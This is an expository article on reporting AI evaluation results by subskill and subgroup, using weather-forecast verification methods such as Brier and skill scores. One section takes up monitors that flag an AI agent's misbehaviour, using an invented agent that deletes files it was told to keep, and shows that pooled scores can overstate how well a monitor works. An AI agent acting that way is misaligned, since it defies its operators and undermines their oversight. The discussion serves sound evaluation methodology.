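# Stratified Verification of AI Evaluations: Reporting Results by Subskill and Subgroup

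## What a benchmark score averages over

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a standard set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, which lets researchers compare different systems on the same questions. Each task in the set is called a test case, item or instance, and might be an arithmetic word problem or a photograph to classify. The scoring rule gives each case a mark, often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers usually then average the marks over all the cases to get an aggregate score, such as "80% correct". Stratified verification means dividing the test cases into parts and computing a score for each part, either in place of the aggregate score or alongside it.

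Researchers want a benchmark score to be evidence of something broader than performance on the test items. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of benchmarks for large language models, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In its example, the widely used mathematics test GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. Even this narrow test mixes abilities. Its creators attribute the difficulty of the problems to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and a model also has to get the arithmetic right. Two models with the same score may therefore be failing for different reasons.

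### Strata and weights

A stratum (plural strata) is a part of the test cases that share a stated property, such as topic, difficulty or user group. Suppose that every case belongs to exactly one stratum. Write aₖ for a model's accuracy in stratum k, and wₖ for the share of the total weight that the stratum carries, so that the weights add up to 1. The aggregate score is then

A = Σₖ wₖaₖ

that is, each stratum's accuracy times its weight, summed over the strata. Any average over cases has this form, whether or not its authors ever thought in terms of strata or chose the weights on purpose.

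Two ways of weighting a benchmark score are common. Weighting by item gives every test case the same influence, so a stratum's weight is proportional to its size. Weighting by category takes the plain average of the strata's accuracies, so every stratum counts equally. The difference can be large. If a test has 900 routine questions and 100 safety-critical ones, such as questions about drug doses where a wrong answer could injure somebody, the safety-critical questions make up 10% of the weight under the first method and 50% under the second.

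| | Routine (900 items) | Safety-critical (100 items) | Weighted by item | Weighted by category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 720 correct (80%) | 80 correct (80%) | 80% | 80% |
| Model Y | 780 correct (86.7%) | 20 correct (20%) | 80% | 53.3% |

Both models answer 800 of the 1,000 items correctly, but Model Y gets four out of five safety-critical questions wrong. Averaging the two category scores separates the models by almost 27 points, but that average still does not show how a model performs in each category. A model that scored 53.3% in both would have the same average as Model Y.

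The tie depends on the weights. Model X leads if the safety-critical items carry more than a tenth of the weight, and Model Y leads if they carry less. If the test had included 150 safety-critical items instead of 100, Model X would have come out ahead with the same accuracies. Item counts often depend on which data is easy to get. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed took their items only from readily accessible datasets, and the item weights in such benchmarks reflect availability more than importance.

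Weighting categories equally is also a choice. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, had a leaderboard that averaged over tasks. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* that a task on understanding sports therefore counted as much toward the overall score as one on causal reasoning. That weighting might be defensible, but the objection is that authors seldom explain such decisions.

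No choice of weights removes this limit, because one number cannot determine two or more unknowns. *AI Cartography* (2026) proves that when a benchmark's items draw on more than one ability, two submissions can have identical totals but different ability profiles. The proof shifts strength from one ability to another while keeping the average chance of a correct answer across the benchmark's items the same. Models X and Y are a simple example. A reader who needs to know the accuracy on safety-critical items therefore needs a separate score for those items.

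### When pooling reverses a comparison

In the example above the total conceals a difference. Pooling can also turn a comparison upside down. Simpson's paradox is the case in which a relation that holds in every stratum disappears or reverses when the strata are combined. It bears the name of Edward H. Simpson, who described it in 1951, although the statisticians Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had noticed similar effects around the turn of the century. Suppose that two models have answered the following questions:

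| | Easy items | Hard items | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 of 100 (90%) | 270 of 900 (30%) | 360 of 1,000 (36%) |
| Model B | 720 of 900 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 740 of 1,000 (74%) |

Model A is ten points better on easy items and ten points better on hard ones, and it loses the pooled comparison by 38 points. The reason is that Model A answered mostly hard items and Model B mostly easy ones. The gap splits into two parts. Let wₖ and aₖ be the weights and accuracies of Model A, and vₖ and bₖ those of Model B. Then

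Σₖ wₖaₖ − Σₖ vₖbₖ = Σₖ wₖ(aₖ − bₖ) + Σₖ (wₖ − vₖ)bₖ

On the right, the sum with (aₖ − bₖ) compares the models within each stratum and comes to +10 points. The sum with (wₖ − vₖ) compares only the mixes of items and comes to −48 points. The pooled result of −38 points is almost entirely due to differences in which items each model answered.

In a comparison of treatments for kidney stones, open surgery succeeded more often than closed procedures on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large stones (73% against 69%), but less often overall (78% against 83%). This happened because doctors tended to use open surgery for large stones, which were harder to treat.

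This reversal cannot happen on an ordinary benchmark, where both models answer the same items with the same weights. In that case wₖ equals vₖ in every stratum, so the term for the mix is zero and only a weighted sum of the differences within strata remains. If all those differences favour Model A, so does their sum. With any common set of weights, Model A in the table would lead by exactly ten points. The concealment in the example of Models X and Y can still occur on a fixed test set.

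This protection is lost when the models receive different cases. On leaderboards built from user votes, visitors type their own prompts and vote for the better answer, so each model's record depends on the prompts it happened to receive. Records of real use have the same weakness as the kidney-stone figures if people take their hard problems to the model they trust most. Excluding runs can cause the same problem, which is easier to miss because the evaluation starts from one fixed set of tasks. Suppose two models attempt 500 easy and 500 hard tasks, and the evaluators drop every run that times out. The first model finishes everything and solves 450 easy and 200 hard tasks, or 65%. The second finishes all the easy tasks and solves 425, but finishes only 100 hard tasks and solves 30. The second model's accuracy on finished runs is lower in both strata (85% against 90% on easy tasks, and 30%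 against 40% on hard ones), but its pooled accuracy is higher, at 455 out of 600, or 76%. If the evaluators counted timeouts as failures, it would score 45.5%.

Some leaderboards rank models by mean win rate instead of average accuracy, and the guarantee for weighted averages does not carry over to them unchanged. Mean win rate is the share of rival models that a model beats on a task, averaged over the tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) explains that this score can change when other models join or leave the leaderboard, whereas the number of tasks on which one model beats another does not depend on which other models are listed. A model that beats a rival on two of three tasks can fall behind it in mean win rate if new models score between the two on the third task.

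Splitting the data is the right remedy for a suspected reversal only if the model did not affect how the data are split. This is one of the conditions that the computer scientist Judea Pearl set for reading a stratified comparison causally. Suppose a coding assistant's records are divided into short and long sessions. A poor assistant makes sessions longer because the user has to keep correcting it, so an easy job ends up among the poor assistant's long sessions but among a good assistant's short ones. Comparing the two assistants on long sessions then compares different kinds of work. Splitting by topic or difficulty avoids this problem because both are fixed before the model answers.

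Researchers sometimes use the term "Simpson's paradox" more loosely. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tests whether training language models to reduce bias on one attribute worsens bias on others. An analysis that ignored context found no such side effect, but one that accounted for context found significant deterioration in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox. Under the stricter definition it is masking, because the harm appears in some strata and vanishes in the average, with no sign that the direction flips in all of them. Masking does not require a difference in the mix of cases, so it can occur on any fixed benchmark, which makes it the more common worry in AI evaluation.

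### Subskills, subgroups and pairs

Strata can be groups of tasks or groups of people. A subskill is a distinct ability that some of a benchmark's tasks require, such as reading comprehension or arithmetic, and subskill scores measure what a system can do. A subgroup is a set of people, defined by one or more attributes, for whom evaluators report results separately, such as speakers of a dialect or women with darker skin. Scores for each subgroup show how well the system serves those people. Reporting results by stratum is called disaggregated evaluation, though researchers use the term most often for subgroups.

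Subskills overlap, since one word problem may require reading, reasoning and arithmetic at once. The formula for A then applies only if somebody assigns each item to a single stratum or splits its weight between strata. For GSM8K, Bean and colleagues suggest annotating how much of each skill every problem requires. People also belong to several subgroups, but the usual obstacle to reporting results by subgroup is that the test data don't record who they are.

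Paired scores are two scores reported together because a developer can improve one at the expense of the other, not because they cover different topics or groups of people. The standard example is a warning system's hit rate, the share of real events it catches, and its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases in which it gives a warning. A filter for dangerous requests has a hit rate of 100% if it blocks every request, and only its false-alarm rate, also 100%, shows that it blocks harmless requests too.

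A paired comparison tests two systems on the same cases and uses the difference between their results on each case. Two models that each answer 800 of 1,000 items correctly may miss the same 200 items or completely different ones, and their totals would be the same either way. Using case-by-case differences can also reduce sampling error, the chance variation that comes from testing on a limited number of cases.

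Meteorologists have dealt with most of these questions for longer than AI researchers have. In forecast verification, they measure the quality of forecasts by comparing them with observations. Stratified (or conditional) verification does this separately for each season, region or type of weather. Meteorologists had a strong incentive to split the results. Where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who predicts a dry day every day is right 90% of the time, but the forecasts are useless. An event's base rate (climatological frequency, in meteorology) is how often it occurs in a population or stratum, and accuracy pooled over many places partly reflects their base rates instead of the forecaster's ability. Meteorologists therefore judge forecasts by skill scores, which measure improvement over a simple reference forecast. The parallel with AI is limited because meteorologists get new test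 cases every day, while benchmark developers have to write or collect theirs.

### The demand for finer reporting

The best-known general call for finer reporting in AI came from Ryan Burnell and 15 co-authors in *Science* in April 2023. They argued that an aggregate score is a poor guide to what a system will do in any one setting, and that developers rarely release the results for individual test cases that would let others find out. Their leading example comes from a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of software that classified faces as male or female. The software was 90% accurate overall, but it misclassified women with darker skin 34.5% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time. Burnell and colleagues add that testing the same system only on light-skinned faces would greatly raise its overall accuracy without making it any better at its job. This would change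 the weights in the notation above but leave the accuracy for each subgroup the same.

Their other examples concern tasks and show several uses for a breakdown. On a spatial reasoning test, systems did much worse on problems about the concept "boundary" than on those about "top" or "bottom", which points to something they had failed to learn. An image classifier that was excellent at telling ships from horses relied on backgrounds and on watermarks naming the source of the picture. In breast cancer screening, an AI system outperformed six radiologists overall but missed several cancers that all six had detected. Those missed cancers matter to a hospital deciding whether to replace its radiologists with the system or have them work alongside it, and the overall result alone would not have revealed them.

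The article ends in four guidelines:

1. Report performance by the features of the problem that are known or expected to affect it, and explain any decision to aggregate.
2. Design benchmarks to test specific capabilities and to vary systematically on important features, with annotations that make a breakdown possible.
3. Publish every recorded result for each system on each test case.
4. Publish the information about each test case, including its labels and annotated features.

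Publishing the individual results may be the most consequential of these, since it lets readers define their own strata instead of relying on the benchmark's. The practice was rare in a 2018 analysis cited by Burnell and colleagues, which found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results, though that analysis predates today's language models. They name HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) as a counterexample because its developers released case-by-case results for a variety of models.

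Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that annotation takes labour, that choosing the features takes expertise, and that splitting the data into smaller groups makes spurious findings more likely. To guard against spurious findings, they recommend using large and diverse sets of cases, correcting for multiple comparisons, and naming the important features in advance where possible. They also say that the effort of a detailed analysis has to be weighed against the consequences of failure, and that no single solution suits every setting. Their examples show that an aggregate score can mislead badly, but they do not estimate how often this happens.

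Bean and colleagues provide a rough count of how many benchmarks break down their scores. They searched 46,114 articles, published up to 2024, from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and 29 expert reviewers coded the 445 that introduced or substantially modified a benchmark for language models. The reviewers recorded whether each article gives scores for any specific subsets of the task, for instance by difficulty. The published codebook lists 363 yes answers and 91 no answers.

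These counts add up to 454, nine more than the number of articles, and the paper does not explain the difference. The counts for several other questions in the codebook also add up to 454 or 455, so there were probably slightly more coded entries than articles. The share of yes answers is about 80% whether the total is 445 or 454. Disagreement between reviewers is a larger source of doubt. On a sample of 46 papers that the team coded twice, the two reviewers agreed on this question 70.7% of the time. Their kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.415, which is moderate at best.

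Even so, a large majority of new academic benchmarks seem to come with subscores of some kind. Where a phenomenon had several components, reviewers recorded that the components were measured separately in 261 cases and not in 46. Two years before this 2025 review, Burnell and colleagues wrote that granular analyses were not yet widely employed, but they meant breakdowns by features that affect performance, in AI evaluations generally. The review counted a score for any subset, including subsets based on input length, document type or difficulty. The subset did not have to matter to anyone or contain enough cases to support a conclusion, and only 16.0% of the reviewed benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review.

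Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the components of a phenomenon separately, though they allow that a combined measure can be useful when no single measure is adequate. By their count, most benchmark authors already compute separate scores. Their codebook does not record whether a subscore appears in the abstract or in an appendix, or whether developers repeat it when they announce a new model. A reader who sees only the 80% at the top of a leaderboard will miss a safety-critical accuracy of 20% in a supplementary table, so the open question is which subscores should be reported beside the total or in place of it.

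## How weather forecasters verify by stratum

Weather services settle much of that question in advance, by agreement. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, prescribes a standard set of scores. Forecasting centres exchange their results through a lead centre, under procedures described by ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The standards also fix strata. For long-range forecasts, the rules reproduced by the Met Office, the UK's weather service, specify four three-month seasons. Experts at a meeting reported by WMO (2012) agreed that two regions should be added to the standard ones, to cover the areas poleward of 60 degrees. A centre that follows such rules cannot pick its seasons or regions after seeing which ones its model did well in.

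### The procedure

The first four steps below follow the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Verification's *Recommendations for the verification and intercomparison of QPFs from operational NWP models* (2004), which sets out the method for rainfall. (QPFs are forecasts of rainfall amounts, and NWP models are the computer simulations of the atmosphere that produce them.) The fifth comes from Hamill and Juras's *Measuring forecast skill* (2006), which explains what goes wrong when forecasters combine strata carelessly.

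1. Divide the cases by something known before the outcome. The recommendations use the season, the region and the lead time, which is how far ahead the forecast looks.
2. Choose a reference forecast for each stratum, meaning a simple forecast that takes no skill to make. Climatology forecasts whatever is normal for the place and season. Persistence forecasts that the next day will be like the last one.
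3. Score the forecasts and the reference on the same cases within each stratum, and give every score a 95% confidence interval.
4. Compare competing models within each stratum, using only the days for which all of them produced a forecast.
5. Combine the strata into one number only if somebody needs one, and describe exactly how.

The first step matters because people can only use a stratum that they can recognise in time. Someone reading a forecast in January can look up how well the model does in winter, but can't know beforehand that a day belongs to the stratum "days on which it poured", so strata defined by outcome need separate treatment.

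The reference forecast's score shows whether the weather was easy or difficult to predict. Many common scores use random chance as the reference, but the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Verification points out that few forecasters guess at random, and asks centres to report how well persistence forecasts scored on the same days. For climatology, it prefers averages from a long record to those from the test period, because the long record is more stable.

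### The Brier score and the skill score

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, was looking for a score that forecasters could not improve by announcing something other than what they believed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed one for forecasts that state a probability. For an event that either happens or doesn't, write fᵢ for the forecast probability on occasion i, and let oᵢ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score over n occasions is

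BS = (1/n) Σᵢ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

A perfect forecaster gets a Brier score of 0, and one who is certain and wrong every time gets 1. Brier's original version added the squared error for "no rain" to the squared error for "rain", so his scores are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.

To see why honesty pays, suppose that the event has probability p and the forecaster announces f. The expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

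The last term is zero only if f equals p, so the forecaster does best by announcing p. The forecaster cannot change the term p(1 − p), which meteorologists call the uncertainty. It is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5, and shrinks towards zero as the event becomes very rare or nearly certain. A forecaster who says "1%" every day about an event with a probability of 1% will get a Brier score of about 0.01, which looks excellent but takes no skill.

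A skill score corrects for this by measuring improvement over the reference. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, the online guide of the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, gives the general form, where S stands for any score:

skill = (S_forecast − S_reference) / (S_perfect − S_reference)

A perfect Brier score is 0, so the formula becomes

BSS = 1 − BS / BS_reference

The Brier skill score (BSS) is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts as good as the reference, and negative for worse ones.

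Brier's paper includes an example of ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19 on his scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said "30%" every time would have scored 0.42. Relative to that constant forecast, the skill is 1 − 0.19/0.42, or 0.55. (The doubling in Brier's version cancels out in the ratio.) But forecasters do not know in advance how often it will rain. If past records had suggested 20%, repeating that figure would have scored 0.44. Relative to that reference, saying "30%" every time would have a skill of about 0.05, even though it does not distinguish wet days from dry ones.

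Brier noted that a forecaster gets credit for recognising a departure from normal conditions, even if the forecaster cannot distinguish one occasion from another within the period. That credit seems fair if the forecaster foresaw an unusually wet spell. It is much harder to defend if the departure is a permanent difference between two places that everyone already knows about.

### Two islands with unpredictable weather

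Thomas Hamill published a comparison of forecasting methods in which wind-speed forecasts five days ahead scored as highly skilful on a standard measure. This did not match what forecasters know about predicting wind that far ahead. Josip Juras found implausibly high skill in another group's rainfall results. To learn how such scores arise, Hamill and Juras simulated a planet whose weather nobody could forecast with any skill.

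Hamill and Juras simulated a planet covered by ocean except for two small islands. The daily maximum temperature on each island is a random draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is +α on the first island and −α on the second, so a larger α means a bigger difference in climate. The forecasts for each island are random draws from the same distribution, independent of the actual temperature on any day, so they contain no information beyond the local climate. For each value of α, Hamill and Juras generated 40,000 days per island and used 100 simulated forecasts a day to estimate the probability of a temperature above zero.

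When the islands had the same climate, the pooled skill was zero, as it should be. The skill rose with α on all three measures tested, even though the forecasts had not improved. The increase came from the reference forecast. In the pooled data, the event happens half the time, so the conventional calculation compares every forecast with a constant 50%. On a warm island where the temperature nearly always exceeds zero, a forecast close to 100% is far better than 50%, but making it requires only knowledge of the island's climate.

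A little algebra gives the size of the effect for the Brier skill score. Write wₖ for the share of cases in stratum k, pₖ for its base rate and p̄ for the pooled base rate. Then

p̄(1 − p̄) = Σₖ wₖpₖ(1 − pₖ) + Σₖ wₖ(pₖ − p̄)²

The left side is the score of the pooled reference. The first sum on the right is the score of a forecaster who knows only each stratum's base rate. The second sum measures how much the base rates differ, and dividing it by p̄(1 − p̄) gives this forecaster's apparent skill, which is zero only if all the base rates are equal.

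### An illustration: a monitor that knows only the task type

The same thing can happen with AI systems. A monitor is a program that reads what an AI agent does and estimates the probability that the agent is misbehaving, for instance by deleting files it was told to keep. In an invented example, an agent works on two types of task, with 1,000 sessions of each, and misbehaves in 900 type A sessions and 100 type B sessions. The monitor ignores the agent's actions and uses only the task type, giving a probability of 0.9 for every type A session and 0.1 for every type B session.

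| | Type A | Type B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of misbehaviour | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Brier score of the monitor | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Brier score of the base rate as a forecast | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Brier skill score | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 |

The pooled Brier skill score is 1 − 0.09/0.25, or 0.64. Within each type, the score is 0 because the monitor's forecast is that type's base rate.

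The last row uses another common measure, the area under the ROC curve. (ROC stands for "relative operating characteristic" in meteorology and usually for "receiver operating characteristic" elsewhere.) To turn probabilities into alarms, someone sets a threshold and flags every session above it. A lower threshold raises the hit rate but also tends to raise the false-alarm rate. The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen misbehaving session gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. An area of 1 is perfect, and guessing gives 0.5.

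A threshold on this monitor can have only three results. A threshold above 0.9 flags nothing, and one below 0.1 flags everything. A threshold in between flags every session of type A, which catches 900 of the 1,000 misbehaving sessions and raises false alarms on 100 of the 1,000 harmless ones. The curve therefore runs from (0, 0) through (0.1, 0.9) to (1, 1), and the area beneath it is 0.90. Within a single type, the monitor gives every session the same probability, so all pairs are ties and the area is 0.5.

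Suppose that a second monitor reads the sessions. It flags 85% of the misbehaving sessions and 15% of the harmless ones in both types. Its area is 0.85 both within each type and when pooled. A buyer who compared pooled areas would choose the first monitor, even though it cannot distinguish between sessions of the same type.

Someone who doesn't know which type of task is riskier could use the first monitor to decide where to send human reviewers, but it adds nothing for an operator who already knows the two base rates.

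Even when a monitor has skill, the pooled score makes it hard to see how much. A third monitor with half the first's Brier score in both types would have a skill of 0.5 within each type instead of 0, but its pooled skill would be 0.82 instead of 0.64. Hamill and Juras likewise warn that when climates differ greatly, mediocre and excellent forecasts both score near the top of the scale.

Splitting the results does not fix the problem if the reference stays the same. Suppose an evaluator computes the first monitor's skill separately for each type but keeps the pooled base rate of 0.5 as the reference. The reference then scores 0.25 and the skill is 0.64 in both types, so the evaluator would conclude that the monitor is equally good in both. Forecasters choose the reference in a separate step because it has to change with the stratum. The distortion is smaller when the base rates are closer.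 With rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the base-rate monitor's pooled skill would be only 0.04 and its pooled area 0.60.

### When the skill itself differs between strata

The islands had no skill to find. In practice forecasts are better in some places than in others, and pooling then raises the question of how much each place counts. Hamill and Juras studied this with the equitable threat score (ETS), which weather services use for yes-or-no forecasts of rain:

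ETS = (hits − chance hits) / (hits + misses + false alarms − chance hits)

Chance hits are the hits a forecaster would expect from issuing the same number of rain forecasts on random days. The formula has no separate term for correctly forecast dry days, because in a dry climate they would dominate the score. In an invented example from the JWGFVR guide, a forecaster predicts rain on 120 days of a year, it rains on 105, and 82 days are in both groups, which leaves 23 misses and 38 false alarms. Chance alone would give 120 × 105 / 365, or about 34.5 hits, so the ETS is 47.5/108.5, or 0.44. The guide says that subtracting chance hits allows fairer comparison between wet and dry regimes. Pooling across those regimes is still unsafe, because the conventional calculation works out chance hits from the pooled totals.

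In their second simulation, Hamill and Juras kept the weather on the first island unpredictable but gave the second island good forecasts, with a correlation of 0.9 between forecast and observed temperature. The event was now a temperature above 2. They then made the second island's temperatures more variable without changing the correlation, which made the event more common there.

| | Event frequency, island 2 | ETS, island 1 | ETS, island 2 | Pooled ETS | Plain average |
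|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same variability on both islands | 3% | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Island 2 three times as variable | 26% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

In the first row, the pooled score is close to the average of the two islands' scores. In the second, it nearly equals the better island's score, although both islands still supply the same number of days. The event happens on only about 2% of days on the first island, so more than 98% of the pooled hits come from the second, and days on the unpredictable first island hardly affect the result. Pooling can also make skill look too low if the good forecasts are for the place where the event is rare, but Hamill and Juras say overestimates are more common in their experience.

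They then looked for the effect in real forecasts for the contiguous United States, covering January and February from 1979 to 2003 on a grid with a spacing of about 32 kilometres. The forecasts were for one to two days ahead, and the event was more than 5 millimetres of rain in 24 hours. They mapped the ETS at each grid point and found much higher scores in the south-east and along the west coast than in the north-western Great Plains. The map closely resembled a map of how often such rain falls.

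Adding up hits, misses and false alarms across the country gave an ETS of about 0.415, but most grid points scored well below that. Hamill and Juras then sorted the grid points into six categories by how often the event occurs there, computed the ETS within each category, and averaged the six results, weighted by the number of grid points in each. The score fell to about 0.28. Using more than six categories made no appreciable difference.

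Both 0.28 and 0.415 are valid measures of skill. The lower figure weights each part of the country by its area, while the higher one is dominated by places where heavy rain is common. Someone interested mainly in those places might prefer a figure nearer the higher one. But readers of a national score are likely to assume that it describes forecasts in a typical part of the country, and few parts scored as high as 0.415.

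In an appendix to its recommendations, the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Verification prefers pooled statistics to averages of daily scores because they are more robust. This seems at first to conflict with reporting by stratum. The group's example uses frequency bias, the number of rain forecasts divided by the number of times it rained. A model has a perfect bias of 1 on 29 days, but on the 30th it predicts rain over a wide area that stays almost dry, giving a bias of 10. The daily values average 1.30, while pooling all 30 days gives 1.03, which is a much better description of a model that was wrong on only one day.

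The two pieces of advice apply to different situations. Days in the same region and season have roughly the same base rate, so pooling them makes the score more stable without inflating it. Base rates can differ between regions and seasons, however, and the working group warns that pooling can inflate the ETS if the model is only distinguishing one season or region from another. A sensible rule is to pool data only when the base rates are similar.

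### The remedies and their cost

Hamill and Juras recommend computing scores separately for groups of cases with similar event frequencies, if there is enough data. For readers who still need one number, they give two ways to repair the Brier skill score. One keeps a single ratio but replaces the pooled reference with the average score of the local references. This returns the skill on the first pair of islands to zero, and would do the same for the base-rate monitor. It does not solve the problem in the second simulation, because places with more uncertainty still carry more weight. The other solves both problems by computing a skill score for each stratum and averaging these scores, weighted by the number of cases. If two places with equal numbers of cases have skills of 0 and 1, the summary is 0.5.

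Another remedy is to change the event so that it is equally common everywhere. Forecasters can ask whether the temperature exceeds the local median instead of whether it exceeds zero. The base rate is then 50% on both islands and the false skill disappears. Hamill and Juras concede that this may no longer answer the researcher's question. A farmer worried about frost needs to know whether the temperature will fall below zero. The same problem arises with monitors. An evaluator could ask whether a monitor picks out the worst tenth of sessions within each task type, but an operator may need to know about every session in which the agent deletes files.

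Their last two recommendations take little effort. Authors should describe in full how they calculated a score, since small changes in method can greatly change the result. Before scoring any real forecasts, they should also run the climatological forecast through the same calculation and check that its skill is zero. That check would have immediately exposed the problem with the monitor.

Splitting the cases leaves fewer in each stratum, so the separate scores vary more by chance, and Hamill and Juras caution that one extreme stratum can distort an average of skill scores. The base rates also become less certain. If an evaluator estimates them from the test cases, the reference has an unfair advantage because it is calculated from the same outcomes it is scored against, and good forecasts look worse than they are. With ten independent cases in a stratum, the reference's Brier score will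 on average be 10% lower than that of a forecaster who knows the true long-run rate. Hamill and Juras advise taking the base rates from a long independent record or, where none exists, using cross-validation, which estimates the rate for each case from data that exclude that case.

Statistical tests can help decide whether strata can safely be combined. Hamill and Juras quote the statistician William Cochran, who wrote in 1954 that researchers should not combine tables of results if the event's probability obviously varies between them. Cochran's test, and a related one by Mantel and Haenszel, assume that the cases are independent. Neighbouring points on a weather map violate this assumption, because a model that misforecasts a storm at one point usually does so at the next. AI evaluations have a similar problem when they include many reworded versions of one question or repeated runs of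 one task.

### Which strata move the total

To relate an overall skill score to the separate scores for each stratum, Richling, Grieger and Rust (2025), in *Decomposition of skill scores for conditional verification*, split the overall score into contributions from each stratum. Their method works for any score that averages an error over cases, including the Brier score.

Let F be the average error of the forecasts and R the average error of the reference, and let Fₖ and Rₖ be the same averages within stratum k. As before, wₖ is the stratum's share of the cases. If a perfect forecast has an error of zero, the overall skill is

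(R − F) / R = Σₖ wₖ(Rₖ − Fₖ) / R

because both averages are weighted sums over the strata. Multiplying and dividing each term by Rₖ gives

total skill = Σₖ wₖ × (Rₖ / R) × (Rₖ − Fₖ) / Rₖ

The share wₖ is the frequency weight. The middle factor, Rₖ/R, is the reference weight, which is above 1 where the reference does worse than its own average. The last factor is the skill within the stratum. The product of the two weights is the stratum's share of the reference's total error. These shares add up to 1, so the total is a weighted average of the strata's skills, with extra weight on strata that are harder for the reference.

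Richling and colleagues illustrate this with invented forecasts for two 30-year periods. In their first set of cases, the reference has an average error of 0.26 in one period and 2.70 in the other. They halve the forecast error in one period at a time and measure how the total changes. In a second set, they do the same with a reference that is about equally accurate in both periods.

| Reference errors in periods 1 and 2 | Change | Skill, period 1 | Skill, period 2 | Total skill |
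|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 and 2.70 | none | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 0.26 and 2.70 | error halved in period 1 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 0.26 and 2.70 | error halved in period 2 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 0.26 and 0.24 | none | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 0.26 and 0.24 | error halved in period 1 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| 0.26 and 0.24 | error halved in period 2 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

With the uneven reference, increasing the skill in the first period from 0.15 to 0.58 raises the total skill score by only 0.04, while a similar improvement in the second period raises it by 0.42. The average reference error is 1.48, so the reference weights are 0.18 and 1.82. Each period has half the cases, so the first accounts for 9% of the total score's weight and the second for 91%.

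The team also applied the method to a German system that predicts temperatures several years ahead. They divided the forecasts by whether the North Atlantic was in a warm, neutral or cool phase of its slow natural cycle when each forecast began, which satisfies the rule that strata should be known in advance. Over part of the North Atlantic west of Europe, a high-resolution version of the system had no overall advantage over an older low-resolution version. Its skill relative to the older version was −0.55 in the warm phase, about −0.2 in the cool phase, and positive in the neutral phase. The older version already did well in the warm phase, so that phase had a reference weight of only 0.5, against 0.9 for the cool phase. As a result, the two phases lowered the total by similar amounts, and Richling and colleagues advise developers to look at both. They add that the study does not fully account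 for uncertainty and that the results depend partly on how they defined the region and the ocean's phases.

The decomposition also shows why Hamill and Juras's first repair leaves the weights unequal. When each stratum's own base rate is the reference, the reference's Brier score in that stratum is pₖ(1 − pₖ). Suppose an AI agent misbehaves in half of its sessions on one type of task and in 1% on another, and an evaluator tests a monitor on equal numbers of both. The reference scores are 0.25 and 0.0099, so the second type gets less than 4% of the weight. If the monitor went from no skill to perfect skill on the rarer misbehaviour, its overall skill would rise by less than 0.04. If that misbehaviour is the more dangerous kind, the overall score is close to useless for judging progress on it, even with the correct reference.

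The contributions therefore show which strata drive the total, and these can differ from the strata that matter to users. Richling and colleagues suggest using the contributions to set priorities, since a stratum where the reference does badly leaves more room for improvement. They also note that the reference may do badly there simply because the outcome is hard to predict, which would make progress harder too.

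### What carries over to AI benchmarks

The forecasters' methods apply most directly to AI systems that predict whether something will happen, such as monitors, content filters and medical classifiers. These systems have hit rates and base rates, and often produce probabilities. Pooling their results across groups with different base rates carries the risk that Hamill and Juras described. Evaluators can also easily copy the zero-skill check by scoring a dummy system that uses only each group's base rate.

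Ordinary accuracy is a plain average, so pooling it adds no false skill like that seen on the islands, though the result still depends on how the groups are weighted. But accuracy isn't measured against a reference. For multiple-choice questions, random guessing is an obvious one to use. A model that gets 60% on questions with two options and 40% on questions with four has the same skill relative to guessing in both groups, because (60 − 50)/(100 − 50) and (40 − 25)/(100 − 25) both equal 0.2. For a task such as fixing a bug in a large program, guessing would almost never succeed, so the skill score would be nearly the same as the accuracy.

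Evaluators could instead use an older model as the reference, much as forecasters use persistence. This helps show whether a new model has improved more in one stratum than in another. But an AI developer chooses the older model, and choosing a weak one makes the new model look good. Skill measured against last year's model is also not comparable with skill measured against this year's. Both problems are smaller with climatology, because it comes from the weather itself and changes slowly.

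Most benchmarks also lack long records. Hamill and Juras could use 25 winters of data to estimate how often heavy rain falls at each grid point. A typical benchmark is a single collection of questions, and its developers decided how common each kind of case would be. If developers test a filter on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, they have set the base rate at 50%. Skill relative to that rate measures improvement over guessing a 50% chance of harm for every request, which nobody would do in a service where one request in a thousand is harmful.

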